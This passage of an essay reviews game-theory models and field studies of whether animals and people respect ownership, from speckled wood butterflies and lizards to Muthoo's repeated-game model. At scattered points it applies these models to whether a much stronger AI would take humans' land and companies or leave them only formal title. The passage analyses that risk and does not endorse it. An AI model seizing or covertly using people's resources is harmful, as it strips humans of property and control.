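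More fighting means fewer floaters, so each territory gets fewer visits, about 0.9 per unit of time instead of 10 in this example. Fewer visits make the territory more valuable to its owner, who then has more reason to defend it, while the same feedback makes floaters more cautious. This difference arises even though neither side is stronger or values the territory more at the outset.

Kokko and colleagues found four outcomes that can be stable:

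- **No respect.** Owners always defend and floaters always challenge. This is Grafen's case, and it is more likely when floaters die young, owners live long, floaters find few territories and fights are rarely fatal.
- **Complete respect.** Floaters never challenge. This needs risky fights and a high death rate among owners, which creates vacancies.
- **Partial respect.** Owners always defend and floaters sometimes challenge.
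- **The paradoxical rule.** Owners leave and intruders replace them without a fight.

The feedback does not eliminate the paradoxical rule, which is stable whenever complete or partial respect is. Kokko and colleagues therefore asked which outcome a population would reach if it began with no respect. They drew 1,000 random sets of values, with the three death parameters between 0 and 1 and the inspection rate between 0 and 10. The population stayed at no respect in 398 cases and moved to complete or partial respect in 592. It reached the paradoxical rule in only 10, and in those the owners' background death rate averaged 44 times that of the floaters.

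This is a good explanation of why the paradoxical rule should be rare. The other two numbers are harder to interpret because they show how common each outcome is when all parameter values are equally likely, and real species are not spread evenly over that range. The 592 cases also combine full respect with partial respect, which can be weak. But partial respect does solve Grafen's puzzle about why intruders bother to approach owners, since a visit sometimes leads to a real challenge.

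### What changes when some fighters are stronger

Kokko and colleagues then made half of all newborns strong and half weak. Strength was not inherited. In their main example, floaters challenged at about 40% of encounters when all animals were equally strong. This fell to about 23% when a strong animal always beat a weak one. Strong animals had accumulated as owners, making up 94% of owners and 48% of floaters.

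In the model, animals know only whether they own a territory, not how strong they or their opponents are. An average floater in this example would win about 27% of its fights. A strong floater would win about 53%, since it beats every weak owner and half of the strong ones, while a weak floater would win about 3%. Floaters hold back because each has to assume that it is average.

A strong floater that knew its own strength would have better odds than any floater in the version with equal fighters. So the result shows that a large gap in strength makes owners safer when challengers can't tell whether they are strong or weak, not that the gap alone protects owners. A much stronger AI would probably know that it was stronger.

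Even under this assumption, differences in strength had a modest effect elsewhere in the model. When losers had a 35% chance of dying, the population showed no respect for ownership if fighters were equal and partial respect if the stronger always won, but in the second case floaters still challenged in 78% of encounters.

### Other routes to partial respect

A few individuals that never respect ownership can also help the rest of a population to respect it. *Replicator dynamics for the game theoretic selection models based on state* (Argasinski and Rudnicki, 2019) models intruders that inspect nest sites at random and fight if both sides are willing. Only owners breed, and their young become intruders. In most of the simulations, the bourgeois rule and its reverse were both stable, and each had an even chance of winning when only those two competed. Adding some pure hawks or doves favoured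 the bourgeois rule.

For some parameter values, though, the bourgeois rule was not stable alone, and the population settled into a mix of bourgeois individuals and a small fraction of hawks. In the run Argasinski and Rudnicki describe, there were 10,000 nest sites, intruders had a background death rate 20 times that of owners, and each hawk had a 40% chance of surviving a fight with another hawk. They ran simulations and left the mathematical analysis for later, so it's unclear how wide a range of values produces this mix. Unlike the bullies in the simulations of Foley and colleagues, these hawks are no stronger than the rest.

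Models in which the same two animals may meet again can produce any degree of respect for ownership. Respect increases as fights become more harmful and further meetings more likely. In *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited*, a contest lasts for many periods and an injured animal can no longer look for a site. When owners had no fighting advantage in such a game, the bourgeois rule held only if intruders sometimes mistook themselves for owners.

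Grafen's argument also suggests that respect for ownership should depend on how unequal holdings are. *Evolutionary routes to stable ownership* (2016) tests this in a model where contestants have equal fighting ability and the successful strategy is to leave others' possessions alone but retaliate against takers. This strategy is stable when one side holds only somewhat more than the other, but fails when the ratio of their holdings is high enough.

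### When the stronger simply takes

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007), an economics paper, models much larger inequalities of power. Everyone is ranked by strength and knows the ranking, and a stronger person can take anything a weaker one has. Taking uses up no resources, nobody gets hurt, and the weak cannot form coalitions. An allocation is an equilibrium if nobody wants something that is unclaimed or held by a weaker person.

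Suppose three people share 10 sacks of grain and each can use at most 4. The strongest takes 4, the next takes 4 and the weakest gets 2. With houses, the strongest picks a favourite, then each person in order of strength picks from what is left. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an equilibrium always exists and that, under standard assumptions, it is efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. The housing allocation is efficient because the strongest person would be worse off in any other house. With that house settled, the same argument applies to the second person and everyone after.

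Weak people keep something in this model only because stronger people have all they can use. If the strongest could use all 10 sacks, the others would get none. Piccione and Rubinstein limited consumption partly because the model would otherwise be uninteresting. They argue that people can physically consume only so much, but they agree that the desire for wealth has no such limit, since people also want wealth for status and influence. Limits on human consumption don't settle whether an AI would run out of uses for land or energy, and what would be left for everyone else in the model depends on that.

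The jungle is also peaceful. Rubinstein notes that if both people know who would win a fight, the stronger one can persuade the weaker one to hand over goods without resistance. An outsider who arrived after the goods had changed hands would see people leaving each other's possessions alone, even though no ownership rule was in force.

The model was partly a joke about economics. Rubinstein used it to show that the kind of theorem economists cite in favour of markets also holds for a society run by force, and added, "Obviously, I am not arguing in favour of adopting the jungle system." An outcome can be efficient in this sense even if the weakest person has nothing.

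Later work gives the weak a larger role. Houba and Luttens (2025), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box*, let the stronger of two people dictate only some allocations, while property rights protect the rest. The two can trade after the coercion ends, and usually both gain. The stronger person therefore uses coercion as a threat, choosing a starting point for trade that leads to a better bargain for themselves. That starting point is rarely the pure jungle outcome.

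Houba and Luttens also describe a 2006 model by Hafer, in which people who start out equal fight over land and work it. Over time the outcomes become biased towards those who already hold land, even though attackers and defenders have the same technology. As in the model by Kokko and colleagues, owners end up with an advantage that wasn't there at the start.

### Property between unequal parties who meet repeatedly

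In the jungle, taking has no effect on how much there is to take. Muthoo's *A Model of the Origins of Basic Property Rights* (2002) drops this assumption. Two parties meet in every period. Each decides how much to work, and then whether to fight for the other's output. If either fights, each has some chance of winning everything the other made, and sometimes neither wins. Fighting injures nobody and destroys nothing, but people work less when they may lose what they make.

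Here is a simple version. Making y units takes effort worth y²/20, and the two parties are equally productive. If property is secure, each makes 10 units at an effort cost of 5, and is left with 5. Without secure property, a party works only in proportion to the share it expects to keep, so someone who loses everything 80% of the time makes only 2 units. The resulting payoffs per period are:

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Weaker side's chance of winning | Stronger side's payoff without property | Weaker side's payoff without property |
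|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 4.20 | 4.20 |
| 60% | 30% | 4.85 | 2.90 |
| 80% | 10% | 5.65 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 5% | 5.41 | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.5% | 5.05 | 0.05 |

Equal parties both gain from property, since 5 is more than 4.2. Each might still be tempted to steal while the other works hard. Muthoo supposes that one theft ends mutual respect for good, so a party weighs a single gain against losses in every later period. Respect then lasts if each party is patient enough, which Muthoo measures by how much next period's payoff counts compared with this period's. The minimum is

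1 − (the party's gain per period from property) / (its chance of winning × the extra output the other makes under property).

For the equal parties, this is 1 − 0.8/(0.4 × 4), or 0.5, so they need to value the next period at least half as much as the current one. In the second row, the stronger side gains 0.15 per period from property and has to value the next period at least 96% as much as the current one.

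In the last three rows the stronger side does better without property, and no amount of patience can sustain respect for ownership. Muthoo finds that life without property leaves everyone worse off only if the parties are similar enough. He stresses this because many writers treat life without property as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone is worse off. A strong but unproductive party facing a weak but productive one has the most to lose from secure property.

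The third column also shows why more strength can help make property secure. As the stronger side's strength grows, its payoff rises to 5.65 and then falls back towards 5, because a victim who expects to lose everything stops working. Muthoo finds in general that strengthening an already strong party can create the conditions for secure property, while strengthening a weak party can destroy them.

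How far this goes depends on whether the weaker side can steal back. If its chance of doing so is fixed at 15% and the stronger side's chance rises from 60% to 84%, the stronger side's payoff without property falls from 6.01 to 4.96, slightly less than the 5 it would get under property. Its payoff falls below 5 because its own output is at risk. If the weaker side can never win, the stronger side gets 5 plus whatever it steals, so it can't do worse than under property.

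Muthoo also allows the weaker side to pay the stronger side to respect its property. In the third row, the stronger side would lose 0.65 per period by respecting property and the weaker side would gain 3.9, so a payment between those amounts would leave both better off. No court enforces the deal, so the stronger side could take the payment and then steal the rest. If the weaker side pays 1 unit per period, the stronger side has to value the next period at about 95% of this one to keep its word. If the weaker side pays 2, about 80% is enough. Muthoo finds that such payments extend the range of cases in which property is secure.

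Muthoo notes that if both parties had unlimited patience, standard results on repeated games would allow them to respect each other's ownership whatever their strengths. He does not find that much patience plausible.

### Where the assumptions differ

The biological and economic models disagree mainly about what a taker gives up.

| Model | What a taker risks or loses | When it takes anyway |
|---|---|---|
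| Grafen | Its life, and so its chance of a territory later | When that chance is very small |
| Kokko and colleagues | The same, but the chance rises as fights kill rivals | When floaters die young or fights are rarely fatal |
| Piccione and Rubinstein | Nothing | Whenever it wants more |
| Muthoo | The other side's future output and the safety of its own | When it is impatient, or the other side poses little threat |

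In Grafen's model, a challenger that is certain to win has nothing to fear from a fight, however good its other prospects are. In the model by Kokko and colleagues, it would hold back only if it did not know its own strength. Muthoo's is the only one of the four models in which such a challenger has a continuing reason to hold back, because it wants the owner to keep working.

That reason applies much less to what people only hold than to what they make. A farmer whose crop is stolen may plant less next year, but seizing land doesn't reduce the amount of it. If AIs did nearly all the work, as in the future that Assadi accepts, humans would mostly own land and companies, and an AI that took these would lose little human output.

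## Field studies: do residents win because they are residents?

In most contests that biologists have watched between wild animals, the resident wins, as it would under the bourgeois rule. Biologists call this the prior-residence effect. Intruders may be respecting residence itself, but better fighters may also be more likely to become residents, or residents may fight harder because the place is worth more to them. Only respect for residence itself would protect a weaker resident that values the place no more than its challenger does.

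For many years the best evidence for that kind of respect came from the speckled wood, a dark brown butterfly with pale yellow spots.

### Davies's removal experiment

Nick Davies had just finished a doctorate on birds at Oxford when he studied the speckled wood butterfly in Wytham Woods, from 25 July to 30 August 1976. He told Sridhar (2018), in *Revisiting Davies 1978*, that he did not yet know Maynard Smith and Parker's paper. His idea came from pied wagtails, which leave their territories to feed and return repeatedly to chase off intruders. He suspected that a newcomer became harder to evict once it had learned its way around. He couldn't catch enough wagtails to test this, so he turned to butterflies, which were easy to net and mark.

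Male speckled wood butterflies wait for females in patches of sunlight on the woodland floor. Davies watched one male for about six hours as he followed his patch 20 or 30 metres across the ground. When another male came down from the treetops, the two spiralled around each other for a few seconds and the visitor left. To check that the owners were keeping other males out, Davies removed them from their patches. Each time, a male from the canopy moved in and began to defend the patch.

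He then waited until a newcomer had settled and released the former owner back onto the patch. The newcomer won every time, even if it had been there for only a minute or two and the former owner had held the patch for hours. Davies had expected the opposite. To check whether time in a net might have weakened the former owners, he also released some of them onto empty patches, and they quickly took possession again. In five cases he put a second male onto an occupied patch without the occupant noticing. When the two males met, they fought far more intensely than usual.

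Davies published his results in 1978 under a title that ended "the resident always wins". They closely matched the bourgeois rule. The same male won as a resident and lost as an intruder, and serious fights broke out only when both males had reason to act as the owner.

The patches were worth having. Davies spent seven and a half hours in an ash tree counting females, and found that males on the ground met many more of them than males in the canopy, although the statistical evidence was weak. Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007), in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, later put a resident and a non-resident together in a large enclosure with one patch of sun. Residents mated about twice as often, mainly because they could spot females flying through the light. But Davies, who compared the patches to seats on a bus, also found that most canopy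 males eventually got one, so a patch was perhaps not worth a long fight.

### Former owners who won their patches back

Per-Olof Wickman and Christer Wiklund (1983) filmed the same species in Sweden and got a different result, reported in *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*. In 17 cases, an owner left for a few minutes, a newcomer landed on the patch, and the owner regained it on returning. Nobody had netted these males, so rough handling can't explain the outcome. In *Game theory in biology*, Leimar and McNamara (2023) describe this as the typical outcome when an owner left and another male moved in.

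Wickman and Wiklund's contests were also longer than Davies's, averaging 50 and 85 seconds on the first two days and about 10 seconds after a week. Contests got shorter as the season went on, and were shorter on warmer days and when there were more males about. Wickman and Wiklund suggested that a patch of sun matters less to both sexes when the whole wood is warm. Davies remembered about three months of cloudless skies in the summer of his study, so his males may have been competing for patches of little value. That could explain why they gave up within seconds, but not why the newcomer always won, since the patch should have been worth equally little to the former owner.

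Stutt and Willmer proposed in 1998 that body heat was the explanation. A male that sits in the sun warms up and flies better, while a male in a net cools down. If so, the newcomers beat Davies's former owners because they were warmer, and residence mattered only because it changed fighting ability. Davies doubted this because males in the canopy are in warm sunshine too. His release of former owners onto empty patches doesn't settle the point, because even a cool male can land on an undefended patch.

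In *Residency effects in animal contests*, Kemp and Wiklund (2004) reported a series of experiments on two populations that differed in appearance. They rejected both the idea that residence works as an arbitrary cue and the idea that body temperature decides contests. They concluded that more aggressive males tend to become residents, and that each win then makes the next more likely. Kokko and colleagues point out that the contests in these experiments always began immediately. They interpret this to mean that nobody respected ownership and residents won because most of the better fighters already had a patch.

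Martin Bergman, Martin Olofsson and Christer Wiklund reported a further test in 2010, using large outdoor cages with one large patch of sun and some smaller, poorer ones. Gremban's *Are Territory Disputes Between Male Butterflies Influenced by Motivation?* (2016) describes the procedure. The researchers put 60 pairs of males together and counted a male as the winner once he had won five contests in a row. They then removed the winner, and the loser took over the empty patch. According to Bug Blog's *Knowledge is power for the sun spot owners* (2011), half of the losers repeatedly met a female during the 30 minutes before the winner returned, and the other half were alone.

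Losers that had been alone won only 17% of the rematches (about 5 of 30), even though they were now the residents, as Davies's newcomers had been. Losers that had met a female won 53%, and their contests lasted longer. In hawk-dove terms, meeting a female had raised V, the value of the prize, for those males.

The result also suggests that the males differed in some lasting way, since a male that had met a female still won only about half the time against one that hadn't. But the experiment can't show whether the original winners were more aggressive by nature or had gained something from winning five contests in a row.

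### Do these males know they are fighting?

Speckled woods have no teeth, claws or horns, which is a problem for any explanation based on the hawk-dove game, in which intruders hold back because they might get hurt. Takeuchi (2016), in *Agonistic display or courtship behavior?*, argues that no one has shown that a male butterfly can harm a rival that declines to display, or that males can reliably tell the sex of a butterfly in flight. He proposes that the spiral flights are mistaken courtship. Each male chases the other in case it is a receptive female, and one leaves when that seems too unlikely to justify the risk, such as the chance that the other insect is a predator. A male that has been in a place for a long time has had longer to learn that it is safe, so he continues the chase for longer and keeps the territory.

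Some odd findings fit this account. The 2026 paper *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies* discusses an experiment in which researchers gave male black swallowtails female-like colouring. These males did worse in contests, and their encounters with other males lasted longer, as one would expect if their opponents found them attractive. In *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* (2019), Kaiser and colleagues marked speckled woods with coloured dots to tell them apart, and males with a red dot won more often than males with a green one. The 2026 paper suggests that red may have made them less attractive to chase. Davies, who had marked his own males with several colours, told Sridhar that he never looked at whether the colour affected how they did, and should have.

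Kaiser and colleagues also found that winners and losers behaved differently before they met, and that losers became bolder after a defeat. The second finding is hard to reconcile with Kemp and Wiklund's suggestion that winning a contest makes a male more likely to win the next, unless winning and losing both make males bolder.

Biologists now largely reject the claim that made the speckled wood butterfly famous, that residents win because they are residents, according to the caption of *Male speckled wood butterflies fighting*, an Oxford University Press resource that accompanies a textbook. Davies told Sridhar that he had been "too quick to jump on arbitrary asymmetry", and that real differences in fighting ability probably decide most contests. Researchers agree less about what decides contests in this species. Kemp and Wiklund favour aggressiveness, Takeuchi favours mistaken courtship,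 and the doctoral thesis *The evolution of territoriality in butterflies* finds no obvious physical difference between winners and losers and gives most weight to motivation. None of these explanations fully accounts for why Davies's newcomers won every time. As far as Davies knew in 2016, nobody had gone back to Wytham to study the species.

### Residents with no visible advantage

The dragonfly *Macrothemis imitans* now looks like a better candidate for a species that respects ownership. Mourão and Peixoto (2014), in *Do morphological and physiological characteristics of males of the dragonfly Macrothemis imitans*, studied males along 130 metres of a Brazilian stream. They watched 31 residents for ten minutes each, removed them, then watched the 31 substitutes that took over. Fights lasted about ten seconds and involved collisions, so injury was possible. Residents won all 99 of their disputes,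 and substitutes won all 81 of theirs.

If the best fighters had already taken the territories, the substitutes should have been weaker males and lost at least a few disputes. Mourão and Peixoto found no difference between residents and substitutes in wing area, dry weight, fat or flight muscle. But they took the residents to the laboratory and never put one back to face his substitute, which was the key test with the speckled wood. They also say that occupants may win because they value the site more than visitors do.

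Takeuchi's review compares owners and intruders in many butterfly species. No single trait marks out the owners:

| Trait | Species in which owners have more | Species in which owners have less | Species with no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body size | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Share of flight muscle | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Fat reserves | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Age | 2 | 2 | 4 |

*Hermeuptychia fallax* appears twice in the rows for size and muscle because studies of it disagree. Kemp (2000), in *Contest behavior in territorial male butterflies*, found a way to separate size from age in *Hypolimnas bolina*, whose older males are larger in spring and smaller in autumn. Takeuchi's table lists owners in this species as older than intruders but no larger.

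This table could mean that fighting ability is unimportant, that it depends on different things in different species, or that nobody has measured the right thing. Takeuchi reports that in the hairstreak *Chrysozephyrus smaragdinus*, males that have held a territory for longer chase for longer, and so tend to win, whatever their physical condition. This is an effect of residence, but it doesn't fit the bourgeois rule, under which a male that arrived a minute ago should do as well as one that arrived yesterday.

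Great tits show the same dependence on time. In *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, Krebs (1982) removed resident pairs, let other pairs move in, and released the original owners after different intervals. The longer the replacements had held the territory, the more likely they were to win. Fights between the two pairs were longer and more physical than ordinary disputes with neighbours or intruders, and they were fiercest at intermediate intervals. Davies had expected this effect of time in wagtails. A bird that has had time to learn where the food and shelter are loses more by leaving, so V rises gradually with time. Davies thought his butterflies might be different because their patches kept moving with the sun, which left them little to learn.

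*Territoriality among male red-winged blackbirds* describes earlier experiments in which males that were removed from their territories and later released nearly always won them back. The researchers favoured the explanation that a territory is worth more to its owner than to a rival, but they couldn't rule out that owners were stronger, because both explanations predict that an owner will return and win after a short absence. If strength alone decided these contests, the strongest males should hold the best territories, but *Competition for territories in red-winged blackbirds* found only a weak link between the quality of males' territories and two physical and two behavioural measures of their competitive ability.

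### Larger intruders and larger prizes

Most of these contests are between animals of the same species and roughly the same size, but white-eared hummingbirds also face larger species. Mendiola-Islas, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Residency in white-eared hummingbirds and its effect in territorial contest resolution*, watched 20 males for eight hours each as they defended patches of flowers in a Mexican fir forest. The males weigh about 3.5 grams, and their patches also attract green violet-ears, at about 4.7 grams, and magnificent hummingbirds, at about 7 grams.

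In 160 hours the researchers recorded 197 intrusions, and no resident lost his territory. This is limited support for the rule that residents win, because residents chased only 32 of the 87 intruders from the larger species, compared with 55 of the 110 from their own. When chased, the larger birds often stayed, perched and went on feeding. Intruders of the resident's own species sometimes fed, but he eventually drove them out. He was best at keeping these intruders from the flowers when his territory was small, perhaps because he noticed them sooner.

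The larger birds did not usually want a territory. They feed by moving from one patch to another, so they could take a resident's nectar without evicting it. A count of evictions would leave out this loss. A similar count might mislead in the case of people and a much stronger AI, because humans could keep formal title to land or companies while the AI used them as it liked.

The male lions that Maynard Smith cited are hard to interpret for another reason. The males of a pride defend it together and are often related. A lion that leaves a receptive female to the male already with her may be respecting possession, or he may be avoiding a fight with an ally he needs.

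Animals stop showing such restraint when a single contest determines whether they reproduce. Leimar and McNamara describe newly emerged honeybee queens, of which at most one can inherit the colony. The queens fight to the death even though they are probably related. Male fig wasps that emerge inside the same fig also fight dangerously, and injuries are worse in species where fewer females emerge. This supports Grafen's argument that a contestant with no later chance to reproduce has no reason to give way. Leimar and McNamara think that an animal's prospects after a defeat explain limited fighting better than the threat of retaliation does.

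### A survey of about ninety species

Kokko and colleagues collected studies that measured the effects of both ownership and fighting ability. Their table covers roughly 90 species, from sea urchins to elephant seals. Ownership had no detectable effect in about 17 of them, including the speckled wood, for which they rely on Kemp and Wiklund. In a similar number, including a dart-poison frog, a salamander and the red-winged blackbird, ownership mattered but fighting ability did not.

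In 14 of the species, among them the American red squirrel, the three-spined stickleback and a funnel-web spider, owners won only when the contestants were close in size. This fits the 1976 threshold, under which a rule can hold between near-equals and fail when one side is much stronger. Kokko and colleagues also note that most studies comparing the two factors found fighting ability more important.

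They think a convention could still be at work, because partial respect can arise in their model even between equal fighters. Finding that owners are stronger therefore doesn't prove that strength is why intruders hold back. This is a fair point, but it also makes an underlying convention hard to test, because almost any pattern of wins is compatible with one.

*Male scent-marks predict fitness via socio-spatial dominance, but not female choice* (2026), a study of lizards, comes closer to separating the influences. It analysed 544 contests with a statistical model that estimated the effect of each factor alongside the others. Residents were three times as likely to win, and males that had won their previous contest were twice as likely to win the next. Residence mattered more in the later stages of the experiment. Raising the body in display had a far larger effect than residence, multiplying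 the odds of winning by 18. The residents may still have valued their sites more than the intruders did.

Reports of the reverse rule, in which the intruder wins, are very rare. Kokko and colleagues knew of only two, one in the social spider *Oecobius civitas* and the other in the goldeye, a North American fish. A resident spider gives up its retreat to an intruder and goes off to take another spider's. Both cases are open to doubt. For the spider, Kokko and colleagues refer readers to a dissenting discussion in Mesterton-Gibbons and Adams's "Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games" (*American Scientist*, 1998). The goldeye evidence comes from staged encounters between captive fish, which may not behave as they would in a river, where the loser can swim away.

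The rarity of conventions that favour intruders counts against the idea that animals settle contests by a purely arbitrary cue, because such a cue should favour intruders about as often as owners. This rarity is compatible with a convention that began with some small advantage for owners.

### Contests that nobody records

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers count. When an ownership rule works well, an intruder sees that a place is taken and leaves, so there is no fight to observe. Kokko and colleagues cite George Turner's 1994 study of fighting in mouthbrooding cichlid fish, which left out the 95% of cases in which the intruder retreated without a fight.

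Residents' measured success rate can depend heavily on whether a study counts only fights or every approach. Suppose 100 intruders each approach a resident, 95 leave at once and 5 fight, and the intruders win 3 of the fights. Residents lose 60% of the fights but keep their places in 97% of the approaches.

Counting every approach can mislead too, because, as Grafen pointed out, many visitors are only looking for an empty territory. Suppose 95 of 100 intruders leave without a fight. If 90 of them only wanted an empty territory, then only 10 intruders were interested in an occupied one, and half of those fought for it. Respect for ownership would then be 50%, not 95%. An observer usually can't tell a visitor that gave way from one that never intended to take the territory.

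Field workers record who wins, while the models are about who is willing to fight. Intruders with poor prospects elsewhere may attack even when they are likely to lose. Residents would then win most fights even if no one respected ownership. Kokko and colleagues therefore urge researchers to measure the share of encounters in which the intruder challenges the resident, as well as who wins.

It is also unclear how much contestants know about each other, whereas the 1976 threshold assumes that both can see which is stronger. *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?* (2025) pools 80 measurements, from 36 species, of how fighting ability relates to contest length. In the 22 species with costly fights, contests lasted longer when the loser was stronger, but the winner's strength made no difference. Takeuchi's review associates this kind of pattern with animals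 that persist until they reach their own limit, without judging their opponent. An intruder of that sort would not base its decision to continue or retreat on the resident's strength.

Removing residents and seeing who replaces them avoids some of these problems but leaves others. A replacement that has held a territory for an hour has had time to learn its value and perhaps win a few disputes, while the former owner has been in captivity. To separate these influences, an experimenter has to control who is stronger, who arrives first and how much each contestant knows about the prize, and that is rarely possible in the field.

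## Controlled experiments: residence against strength, in animals and people

The tawny dragon (*Ctenophorus decresii*) is a small Australian lizard whose males threaten each other with arched backs and hind-leg push-ups, and sometimes lock jaws. In *The Effects of Residency and Body Size on Contest Initiation and Outcome*, Umbers, Osborne and Keogh (2012) controlled both residence and size to compare their effects. They kept 24 males in outdoor enclosures, scored each on an index of weight, length and head width, and staged 60 contests. A small male that defended his own enclosure in one contest entered a larger male's enclosure in another. The residents therefore couldn't have been better fighters to begin with, as they may be in the wild.

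In 12 of the contests, a larger intruder faced a smaller resident. The gap was 1.5 to 1.9 points on the index, or roughly 6 mm for a lizard about 81 mm long. The smaller residents won more often than the larger intruders. When neither lizard was at home, the larger one won more often.

Size has the largest effect on winning in Umbers and colleagues' statistical model, although they call the effect of residence overriding. Being larger multiplied a lizard's odds of winning by about 18, while being the resident and making the first move each multiplied them by about 8. By these estimates, residence alone does not make up for being smaller, but residence and the first move together do. The experimenters did not control which lizard moved first, and residents were more likely to do so.

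It is harder to say whether the lizards were following a convention. Umbers and colleagues rule this out because contests often escalated to wrestling, but they also report that most contests ended without physical fighting and that the occasional bites were short nips at the base of the tail that did no damage. The length of the contests is better evidence against a convention, because they lasted 12.6 minutes on average and an intruder following the bourgeois rule should leave as soon as it recognises an owner.

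The low risk of injury is also evidence against a convention. By the threshold D/V > x/(1 − x), a nip on the tail is probably too minor an injury to make a stronger intruder give way. So the residents more likely won because they knew the ground or had more to lose by leaving it, the explanations Umbers and colleagues leave open.

Residence and size also affect contests in other species, but to different degrees. In snow skinks, residents won 72% of contests between males of matched size, and in a New Zealand jumping spider the larger animal won 92%. Umbers and colleagues cite a study by Jennions and Backwell in which both residence and size affected the length and outcome of fights in the fiddler crab *Uca annulipes*. We can't tell from figures like these how large an intruder has to be before residence stops mattering.

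### When size or rank takes over

The survey by Kokko and colleagues includes a funnel-web spider among the species in which owners won only when the contestants were close in size. The best-studied funnel-web spider is *Agelenopsis aperta*, which lives in the dry lands of the western United States and Mexico and shelters in a funnel attached to its sheet web. Susan Riechert studied its contests over web sites for years, and other biologists have used her work to test whether animals judge their own chance of winning before deciding how to fight.

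Riechert and the game theorist Peter Hammerstein also analysed which ways of fighting would be stable for local populations of this spider. One population did not fight as the analysis predicted, and its territory sizes and choice of prey also differed from predictions. So even a well-studied population may not have reached the stable outcome, which makes it risky to infer the payoffs of a contest from how one population behaves.

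Kummer's baboon experiments allow a comparison by rank. Kummer found that males left a female with the male who had met her first. He and Bachmann then studied a colony of six males and six females, measuring how much each male and female preferred each other before testing when a rival would leave an existing pair alone.

The more a female preferred her present owner, the more middle- and low-ranking rivals respected the pair. The two highest-ranking males did not follow this pattern. Neither the rival's nor the owner's liking for the female made a difference.

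Kummer and Bachmann explained this by what the female would be worth to the rival. A male hamadryas has to herd his females, and a female who prefers her former owner takes more effort to keep and may be lost again. If she dislikes her owner, an attack may free her to choose the rival. They thought this way of choosing fights would be especially useful to males that could not rely on rank.

The result is hard to reconcile with an arbitrary convention, because the first arrival's protection depended on how hard the prize would be to keep. It also suggests that high rank weakens that protection, though only two males were in this position. By the same reasoning, a company whose staff would resign after a seizure would be better protected than a field, because the company would be worth less to the taker, while the field would yield as much to any holder.

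### Residence can change the resident

Residence can also decide a contest by making the resident more aggressive. *The Decision to Fight or Flee* describes experiments in which Rillich and colleagues gave submissive male field crickets an artificial shelter. The males became highly aggressive and often beat an aggressive intruder. The effect first appeared after two minutes in the shelter, peaked after 15, and declined 15 minutes after the experimenters removed the shelter. Wire shelters and shelters with a transparent roof worked less well, and darkness alone had no effect.

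These crickets overcame their initial disadvantage because owning a shelter made them fight harder, not because their opponents deferred to an owner. The advantage also grew with time, as it did for the great tits, and the bourgeois rule does not predict this.

Winning has similar effects. Bakker and Sevenster arranged for some male sticklebacks to win a fight by putting another male into their territory, and for others to lose by putting them into another male's territory. They then tested them in a new tank against inexperienced opponents. The earlier winners won every fight and the earlier losers lost all but one. An owner who has driven off a few intruders may therefore become harder to beat without growing any larger.

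Among staged contests, those of the zebra spider (*Salticus scenicus*), a jumping spider 5 to 6.5 mm long that often hunts on walls, come closest to a pure convention. In *Zebra Spiders May Use Uncorrelated Asymmetries to Settle Contests*, Jacques and Dill (1980) marked females with paint, put them on an artificial wall and watched two at a time for an hour. In 22 trials they saw 304 contests. Spiders that were still when a contest began won 74 of 80. Spiders that were wandering won 84 of 224, mostly against other wanderers, and contests between wanderers seemed to go either way at random. Spiders usually broke off when they were about 5 cm apart, and only three contests ended in physical contact.

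The spot seemed to be worth nothing. The spiders stalk prey from more than 10 cm away, stayed in one place for only about six minutes on average, and won no more often when hungry than when full. Every spider did better when sitting, however much time it spent wandering, so the sitters were not simply the more aggressive individuals.

Jacques and Dill still had reason to write "may" in their title, because they did not choose which spider sat and which wandered, and they did not vary size. They also noticed that some spiders in the field keep to a small part of the available space, which suggests that knowing an area has some value. Davies's result with the speckled wood butterfly looked just as clear, but Leimar and McNamara recount that later work failed to confirm it.

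Another jumping spider may use a different rule. Maynard Smith had heard from a colleague, M. F. Land, that among juveniles of an unnamed species, whichever spider advances first wins the contest. It would make sense for similar animals to use different rules if the choice between them were arbitrary, but Maynard Smith gave no data for the second rule.

Jacques and Dill also report Parker's argument for why the rule that intruders win is so uncommon. An owner displaced under that rule could move a short distance away, return as an intruder and win the place back.

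### People who arrive first

In *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, DeScioli and Wilson (2011) built a virtual world where participants controlled avatars, gathered food that they could convert into cash, and fought each other for it. When the food grew in patches, the avatar that arrived first was more likely to win a fight. When the food was spread evenly, costly fights were rare and arriving first gave no such advantage.

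The failure fits the models, in which a place is worth little to a contestant that can find an equally good one nearby. DeScioli and Wilson see the convention as people's response to the harm that fighting does. On that view, a player who could win with little harm would have less reason to adopt the rule. Their two conditions differed in how the food was spread, not in how strong the avatars were, so the experiment does not show whether first arrivals could have held a patch against a much stronger avatar.

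### Labels, luck and effort

A computer game lets an experimenter remove strength as a factor. Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti (2020), in *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law*, had 474 people, mostly students in Rome, play the hawk-dove game in groups of six. Each person played 30 rounds, each against a random member of the group, for a prize of 50 tokens worth €1. If both players escalated, each lost 25 tokens. If both gave way, each got 15 tokens, because the game charged for sharing the prize. The instructions called the two choices A and B and never mentioned property or possession.

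At the start of each round, something marked out one of the two players. The sessions differed in what this was:

| What marked the player out | How the player got it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A colour | By chance | No clear convention |
| A colour | By winning a treasure hunt | The winner escalated more often than the other player |
| The 50 tokens | By chance | The holder escalated more often, but pairs coordinated somewhat less well |
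| The 50 tokens | By winning a treasure hunt | The holder escalated more often, and pairs coordinated well |
| The 50 tokens | By setting more on-screen sliders in a minute | Holders escalated most often of all |

Only one of the 15 groups with random colours settled on a clear rule, although in theory a random colour should work as well as any other visible difference. Thirty rounds may be too few for a meaningless cue to catch on, but they were enough for possession. No group settled on the reverse possession rule, in which the holder gives way, although that rule is just as stable in the game.

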